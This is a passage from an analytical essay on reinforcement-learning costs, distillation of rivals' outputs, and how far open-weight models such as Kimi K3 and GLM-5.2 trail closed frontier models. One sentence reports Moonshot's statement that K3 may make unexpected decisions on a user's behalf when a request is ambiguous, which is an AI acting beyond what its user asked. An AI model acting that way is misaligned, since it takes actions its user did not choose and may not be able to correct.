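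Suppose a model starts at 0.30 and a developer compares two methods, with $B = 1$ for both. The quick method has a ceiling of 0.52 and gets halfway from the starting score to that ceiling in 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow method has a ceiling of 0.61 and takes 3,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. The quick method leads 0.41 to 0.38 after 1,000 GPU-hours but trails 0.52 to 0.59 after 50,000. A developer that stopped the test early would choose the method that is worse for a large run.

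The ceilings in this example come from an experiment by Khatri and colleagues, in which calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised its estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Anyone who reads the paper can make this change for almost nothing. The argument that reinforcement learning is cheap once the method is known is right in this respect, because followers save most of the cost of the search whenever someone publishes the result.

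But the recipe may not carry over, because Khatri and colleagues worked mainly on maths, with an 8B model. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) compared eleven methods for training agents over 132 runs, using 12,124 H800-hours, or about $24,000 at DeepSeek's rate. Some methods that finished with good scores had been unstable during training, and the more expensive ones weren't consistently better. A follower choosing among published methods for agents still has to run its own tests.

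Large models also fail in ways that small ones don't. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to 8 of 384 small networks. In one run, the router changed so much within 20 steps that the share of barely used networks in the layer Xiaomi examined rose from 0.5% to 22%. Xiaomi found the cause and kept the router fixed in later training. If the faulty run used as many attempts per step as the final one, those 20 steps cost about $1.7 million. Developers who read about this failure can avoid repeating it, but they will probably encounter others.

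The cost also depends on the base model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers ScaleRL, notes that a larger mixture-of-experts model matched the 8B model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and then surpassed it. Reinforcement learning may therefore be cheap mainly for followers that have already paid to train a strong base model or can download one.

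### Why long agent tasks cost more

R1-Zero's training used 512 attempts per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. It cost $202,000, about 4 cents per attempt. Xiaomi used 25,000 attempts per step to train Pro, and its timeline of the final run shows 30 steps. If that was the whole run, Pro made about 750,000 attempts at $3.45 each, around 90 times the price of R1-Zero's. Pro's attempts were much longer, at 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each. Pro isn't much more expensive to run per token, because it uses 42 billion parameters for each token and R1-Zero uses 37 billion.

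A long attempt also gives little feedback for its cost. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, and less when success is rare or nearly certain, because the result is then easy to predict. At a 5% success rate it is about 0.29 bits.

The table compares a maths problem of 6,100 tokens with a coding task of 130,000 tokens and a longer task of 500,000 tokens. The first figure is the average for the maths samples R1 generated for its student models, and the second is the middle of Xiaomi's range.

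| Task | Attempts per million tokens | Bits at 50% success | Bits at 5% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | 164 | 164 | 47 |
| Coding task | 7.7 | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Longer coding task | 2 | 2 | 0.6 |

For the same number of generated tokens, the maths problem provides about 21 times as much reward information as the coding task. The difference is larger if the model can solve half the maths problems but only 5% of the coding tasks, as is common when a follower enters a new domain.

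These figures limit what the reward can convey, but they don't measure how much the model learns. A developer can raise the limit by grading attempts in more detail. Xiaomi's grader compares all 16 attempts at a task and, among those that pass, gives more credit to cleaner solutions. Grading took 12.7% of Pro's reinforcement learning budget, and the rest was split almost equally between generating attempts and updating the model. In an experiment with Flash, the pass rate improved for longer with this grading than without it.

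SFT doesn't have this problem, because it gives feedback on every token. A cold start should therefore save a follower more compute on long coding tasks than on short maths problems. This complicates the argument that reinforcement learning takes little compute once the method is known, because a follower that needs more compute per success gains more from training on a rival's trajectories first, even if they make up a small part of its training data.

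### Hours per attempt

Long tasks also slow down training, and spending more money only partly helps. An agent has to wait for programs to install, compile and run. If every attempt took four hours and each step had to wait for the one before, R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would take nearly five years. Thirty steps would take five days, plus the time for updating the model.

This is one reason to use a few very large steps, as Xiaomi did. Large steps let a developer run thousands of attempts at once, but they need thousands of GPUs and a lot of engineering. The average time per attempt varied 66-fold across 25 of Xiaomi's data sources, so its software pauses unfinished attempts when a step ends and continues them with the updated model. Otherwise the fastest tasks would dominate training, and most of the GPUs would be idle while the slowest tasks finished.

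Even with this system, the final runs broke down repeatedly. Chips developed memory errors, the grader lost its network connection, and unusually long attempts used up the computers' memory. Xiaomi has released its training software, which should spare others some of this work. But one founder told Barber and Denain that trailing developers tended to buy environments more for SFT than for reinforcement learning, because large reinforcement learning systems were so hard to build.

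### Estimates of the compute for one task

Since each task needs many attempts, the compute for a hard one can cost more than the task itself. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated that tasks would soon take 500,000 tokens per attempt. With 64 attempts, at the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for Grok 4, one task costs

$$500{,}000 \times 64 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$480$$

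per training run. They assumed a developer would use each task five times, which gives $2,400.

A post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a wider range of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. One commenter thought this was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred.

At $3.45 per attempt and 16 attempts per task, Xiaomi spent about $55 per task training Pro. This is well within Redwood's range. It is about a ninth of Erdil and colleagues' estimate, mainly because Xiaomi used a quarter as many attempts and each was about a quarter as long. With 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens, the same training would cost roughly $850 per task. Erdil and colleagues' estimate therefore looks reasonable for longer tasks, but a follower can get results like Xiaomi's without training on tasks that long.

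### Buying and generating environments

Followers can buy reinforcement learning environments instead of building them all themselves. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling them in January 2026. They believe that Surge, an American firm with revenue of about $1 billion a year, sells to Moonshot and Zhipu, and that such environments played a huge part in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Chinese investors were trying to set up cheaper local suppliers.

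The market is growing quickly. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the interviewer says that Mercor's annual revenue rate rose from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months. Those figures cover all of Mercor's work, and the firm's investors have an interest in them, but the growth suggests that supply can expand fast.

If a leader pays four or five times the usual price for exclusive rights to a set of tasks, followers have to commission their own. But that price is hard to justify for ordinary tasks that another supplier could reproduce, so exclusivity probably protects only the most unusual ones.

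Models, including a follower's own, can also generate many tasks, as the previous section described. Kourabi and Patel explain how SWE-rebench did this with real software. It started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and kept those that came with suitable tests. A language model then worked out how to install each project, and an automated check confirmed that the tests failed before the change and passed after it. Only 21,336 of the changes, fewer than 5%, became tasks, but the process was automatic.

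Erdil and colleagues argue that developers who rely on cheap tasks will regret it. If a task uses $2,400 of compute over its life, saving a few hundred dollars on its design makes little sense, because a poor task wastes that compute. Erdil and colleagues work for Mechanize, which sells carefully built environments, so they stand to gain if developers believe this. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees also complained about poor tasks, such as replica websites too buggy to use for training.

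The argument is sound for a developer with plenty of compute but weaker for a follower. At Xiaomi's $55 per task, a follower loses little if some tasks turn out badly. Xiaomi relied heavily on generated tasks, but also used requests from its employees, public datasets and tasks from commercial suppliers. Its results suggest that generated tasks work well enough if the developer checks them carefully. They don't show whether generated tasks would be good enough to push a model past the frontier, which requires problems that no existing model can solve and a reliable way to check the answers.

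Xiaomi has also published some of its environments with their checkers, so the next follower can start with those. Of the costs in this section, the cost of environments seems the most likely to fall for followers.

### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026, Epoch AI examined how developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute might make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' outputs. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps these developers more than it helps the leaders. For example, a new method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

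Epoch AI doubts that followers can invent better methods faster than the leaders. Testing an idea takes compute, some ideas help only at large scale, and the richest companies can hire the best researchers. Scarcity may push followers such as DeepSeek to find efficient methods, but leaders can adopt these once they are public.

Epoch AI considers training on the leaders' outputs the most promising way to catch up with less compute, because it clearly favours the company that is behind. It guesses that this makes the compute gap several times smaller. If the gap became three times smaller, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would perform like one with about a third. The leaders could reduce this benefit by reserving their strongest models for selected customers. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do well on a few benchmarks but worse in general.

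Copying the leaders' methods is the possibility most relevant to premise 4, and it has some precedent. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months, with little public information about how it worked. After OpenAI released o1, several developers produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Knowing that something is possible seems to help a lot, even when the method isn't known.

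Epoch AI still thinks copying is not enough to overcome a tenfold gap. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for the training run, and the leader would keep improving in that time. Copying also hasn't removed the need for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, although they can read everything that DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Allen Institute publish.

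Xiaomi's results, which came six months after Epoch AI's analysis, make the final run look more affordable than premise 4 implies. A developer with a strong base model, good tasks and a few million dollars can now reproduce much of what the leading models gained from reinforcement learning a few months earlier. Matching what the leaders are training now is harder, because a follower has to pay for its own experiments and environments before anyone has published what works.

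## What the record of follower models shows

If reinforcement learning and hidden reasoning protect the leading models from distillation, followers' lag should have grown since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first version of o1. The lag should also be longest on tasks that take an agent many hours, and in fields where a rival's outputs are hard to get.

Most measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. This is an imperfect stand-in for comparing leaders with followers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu release the weights of their main models, but Alibaba sells some of its models only through an API. Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, Ergo, doesn't face the chip controls that Chinese developers do.

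### How scores become months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights came out. The scores come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release |
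|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

A follower model's lag is smallest on the day it is released and grows by a day every day after that. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, which gives Raschka's figure of about three months. Counted the same way, Kimi K3 was about 190 days behind by the time K3.1 Pro replaced it.

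Epoch AI avoids this by averaging over every day in a period. Its Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model so far and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. From January to late May 2026, the average lag was four months. The lag would be six months if Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher.

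Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows why the two figures differ. It scored 151.6 at its release on 20 April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. By score alone, K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the margins of error overlap, so the more lenient test may count K2.6 as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of benchmarks. SemiAnalysis compares each generation of models on tests from its own time. By its composite score, an open model first matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. Raschka's 71-day lag for Llama 3.1 is also measured from GPT-4o's release, on 13 May 2024. The two methods therefore differ by nearly five months on how long open developers took to match the same model, so a change of a month or two in any of these figures means little.

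### No clear trend

Epoch AI found an average lag of three months, or about seven index points, from January 2023 to October 2025. The 2026 average is eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, so the gap may not have changed. The 2026 period is also so short that a handful of open releases could determine the result. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the gap had fallen to five points by 1 September, after Kimi K3 came out.

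Raschka's figures don't show a growing lag either. R1's 130-day lag starts at the release of o1-preview, the first public version of o1, so DeepSeek took about four months to reproduce the first reasoning model. Moonshot's two releases in 2026 had shorter lags. However, *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest around R1's release and has been larger since.

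Lambert's own estimate of the lag is longer. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts it at 6 to 18 months but describes it as stable. He had reason to expect it to grow, because the leading companies spend so much more on compute. According to 4o4-ai's summary of his later article, he is surprised that the best closed models haven't pulled further ahead, especially since the second half of 2025.

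Reinforcement learning became a much larger part of training over this period, so a steady lag is evidence that it does not protect the frontier by itself. The lag is weaker evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes capabilities harder to distill, because followers could have used their own reinforcement learning to make up for anything distillation failed to transfer.

### Short tasks and long ones

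The best comparison of short and long tasks comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported tests of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. One set had 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

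The long test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model usually got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open model | Narrow tasks | 20-hour attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

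Both open models were further behind on the long attack than on the narrow tasks, as the argument predicts. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether the models lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to carry out a long plan. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Compounding errors would make runs fail at scattered points, while a missing skill would stop most of them at the same step, but an average over ten runs can hide this difference.

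Open models' lag behind the frontier in cybersecurity shrank while training came to depend more on reinforcement learning, which goes against the argument. In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, compared with 4 to 7 months for these two models.

Mozilla measured the lag on long tasks more generally, using data from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete. METR rates tasks by how long they take a human expert and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. By Mozilla's fit, open models are about 4.4 months behind on this measure. The length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so at any given time they can handle tasks longer by a factor of

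$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

For open models, the length doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely to me as a forecast, 

because the fitted doubling times are sensitive to a few models. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, gives a doubling time of about four months for AI models on software tasks, and at that rate for closed models the gap would barely shrink. Mozilla also campaigns for open AI. Still, a lag of 4.4 months on long tasks is close to Epoch's average for all tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that followers do worst there.

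### Two followers with opposite results

Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3 compares six models on many benchmarks. The table shows two tests with fairly short tasks, then two with longer software projects.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.5 | 91.2 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 93.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 82.7 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 83.4 |
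| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 46.2 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 67.0 |
| SWE Marathon | 42.0 | 13.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 14.0 |

GLM-5.2 fits the prediction. It was about 3 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on GPQA Diamond and 6 on Terminal-Bench, but about 26 behind on both of the longer tests. But Kimi K3, which came out a month later, was within 6 points of Sol on all four tests and had the highest score on SWE Marathon.

A large difference in scores need not mean a long lag. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, scored 14.0 on SWE Marathon, only a point more than GLM-5.2 scored in June. Claude Opus 4.8, released in late May, scored 40.0. Scores on very long tasks can rise so quickly that a follower two months behind scores far below the leader.

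The comparison isn't entirely even. The models ran in different agent software, GLM-5.2's coding scores mostly come from Zhipu, and Fable 5's scores may include answers from Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable 5 refuses a request. The software made little difference on DeepSWE, at least, where K3 scored 67.3 with the leaderboard's standard agent.

Independent tests also place K3 near the frontier. codepointer reports that K3 scored 57.1 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, compared with 59.9 for Fable 5, 58.9 for Sol and 51.1 for GLM-5.2. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that K3 came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, the same firm's test of agents doing office work. Fable 5 led by 35 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 55% of direct comparisons.

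Moonshot says that K3's training emphasised long, difficult tasks and that, as a side effect, K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when a request is ambiguous. This behaviour is at least consistent with heavy reinforcement learning on tasks that an agent has to finish without asking questions. This suggests that a follower can keep up on long tasks if it trains for them.

But the benchmarks may miss some of the leaders' advantages. Moonshot itself reports a noticeable gap in user experience between K3 and both Fable 5 and Sol. According to 4o4-ai, Lambert also finds closed models more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies a technical area that closed developers could dominate, possibly through online reinforcement learning on feedback from their own users. A follower can't buy that feedback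 through an API and would struggle to collect its own if it had few users.

### Fields where outputs are scarce

Cybersecurity is a good test of whether scarce outputs slow followers down, because the leading providers block many requests that involve attacks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI in October 2026, measured the lag with a cybersecurity version of the ECI. The best open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier.

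This is about twice Raschka's three months for general ability, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Barry's measurement came before the release of K3.1 Pro, the model behind Raschka's figure. The lag in cybersecurity may also come from a sudden advance by the leaders, which leaves followers further behind for a while, whatever caused it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its result for GLM-5.2 didn't predict whether followers would match those jumps.

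In tests by the American and British governments, follower models trailed the frontier in cybersecurity. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that a British test found K3 far behind the frontier in cybersecurity, despite its high scores on other tests.

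K3 is similarly weak at research-level science. It is far behind the leading American models on CritPt, the physics benchmark. It also scored 43.5% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, about 10 points below Fable 5, although it was slightly ahead of Fable on GPQA Diamond. Good answers to research-level problems are scarce because few people can write or check them. This makes both imitation and reinforcement learning harder, so these results can't show which of the two is holding K3 back. The difference in CritPt scores also doesn't show how many months K3 is behind.

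The Decoder says that K3 lags in maths too, and that its weaknesses in maths and cybersecurity could be signs of distillation, presumably because a model trained on a rival's outputs will be strong in the areas those outputs cover and weak elsewhere. But a model trained by reinforcement learning is also strongest where its developer built environments, as DeepSeek found with V3.2, so uneven skills don't show how a developer trained its model.

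Scarcity is also an unlikely explanation for a lag in maths, because customers can ask a closed model as many maths questions as they can pay for, and the answers are easy to check. Hidden reasoning would better explain such a lag, though it could equally come from a weaker base model or too little reinforcement learning.

### Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and their possible teachers

Release dates limit which public models a follower could have learned from. The table combines dates from scaling01 and Epoch AI.

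| Closed model | Released in 2026 | Days before Kimi K3's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7 |

Moonshot can't have used much data from Sol to train K3, because Sol came out only a week before it. Lambert's point that Fable 5 probably came too late largely applies to Opus 4.8 too, because Moonshot needed most of its SFT data before it trained K3's specialists. The most recent models Moonshot could have used extensively were probably Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, although it might have added some data from Opus 4.8 late in training.

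K3 scored higher than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on all eight coding benchmarks in Moonshot's launch post. Its 42.0 on SWE Marathon was three times GPT-5.5's score. A student model can sometimes beat its teacher by learning from several teachers or only from their best work, but such a large difference makes it unlikely that K3 learned this skill from GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 is a more plausible source. If K3 didn't learn it from Opus 4.7 either, Moonshot's own reinforcement learning must have contributed a lot.

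The timing makes distillation more feasible in GLM-5.2's case. Its scores on AISI's narrow tasks were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which had been on sale for four months, long enough to collect data and train on it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists GLM-5 in February, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, so Zhipu also had several chances to add newer data. But a follower that used none of the leading model's outputs could also be four months behind, so the dates show only that distillation was possible.

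The developers haven't published enough to settle the question. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot states in its technical report that it built all nine of K3's specialist teachers itself. That covers the last stage of training but not the data that prepared the model for reinforcement learning. NVIDIA, which hosts K3, lists the model's training data, and how it was collected and labeled, as undisclosed. Zhipu titled its announcement *GLM-5.2: Built for Long-Horizon Tasks*, which fits a focus on agents.

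In similarity tests published in August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues found that Kimi K3 was unusually responsive to Claude's reasoning style. They call the result suggestive but inconclusive.

### Disagreement over why the gap is small

Governments and developers disagree about how much of followers' progress comes from distillation. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its report, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), quotes people on both sides.

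A US official said the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. When US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

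The documents show that distillation is widespread in China. In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72B Qwen model. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages for small Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers with few chips because they pay for the answer to a difficult question once and can reuse it in training.

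These examples don't show that distillation explains the performance of the best Chinese models, because the projects trained small or medium-sized students for particular purposes, often with old teachers. For instance, a February 2026 paper used GPT-4o, then almost two years old, to write plans for coordinating programming agents. Anthropic's February report is better evidence about the leading developers, but it measures how much they collected without showing how much they gained from it.

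The other side can point to specific advances, such as K3's 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency. As genaiassembling notes, K3's design also builds on several of DeepSeek's published ideas, including a compact form of attention and a way to balance load across the model's expert networks. Followers can therefore keep pace partly by learning from each other's papers. But neither side has measured how much each factor contributed.

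The official also assumes that the gap has narrowed. AISI's tests support this for cybersecurity up to mid-2026, but Epoch's general index shows no narrowing between its two periods. If the gap stayed the same while American companies spent far more, distillation could still have mattered a great deal by keeping the gap from growing.

### Other influences on the lag

Compute is the most obvious of these. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's advantage in compute spending over MiniMax and Zhipu is even larger than Anthropic's. Chip controls help keep Chinese developers short of compute, and the US government announced further restrictions on 16 November. Moonshot had so little to spare after K3's launch that it stopped accepting new subscriptions, according to genaiassembling. If Chinese followers fall behind in 2027, a shortage of chips could be the reason, even if distillation works as well as ever.

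Amazon's Ergo shows that access to chips isn't enough either. Amazon can buy chips that Moonshot can't, but Ergo was 175 days behind at release, while Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Distillation might explain the difference if Moonshot trained on rivals' outputs and Amazon did not, but neither company's training data is public. Amazon may also have spent less on its model or had less experience with reinforcement learning.

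All the measurements are also limited to models that outsiders can test. Epoch points out that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models, and Raschka notes that they may have reached a given score earlier with a private one. The true lag is therefore probably longer than any of these figures. Withholding a model also prevents followers from distilling it, so the measurements omit the models best protected from copying.

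Followers may also do better on public benchmarks than in real use. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch thinks followers probably tune their models more aggressively for public tests. This would make the lag look shorter than it is in every period, but it would hide a growing lag only if followers had become better at this tuning over time. Distillation could have a similar effect, since a student model trained on narrow data may learn what the benchmarks test and little else.

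Blocking accounts can reduce how much text followers get, but it doesn't change what that text could teach them. The proxy services in Anthropic's February report replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them, so bans alone may have achieved little at first. If providers have become better at blocking accounts or protecting hidden reasoning, the effect would appear only in followers' next models, where it would be easy to mistake for a limit on what imitation can teach.

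Finally, if AI speeds up research at the leading companies, the difference in ability could grow even while the lag in months stays constant. The length of the tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If faster research halved that doubling time, the same lag would mean tasks about three times as long. Followers also get some of this speed-up. Moonshot says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run a model on its chips. But the leading companies can do such work with stronger models, including some they haven't released.
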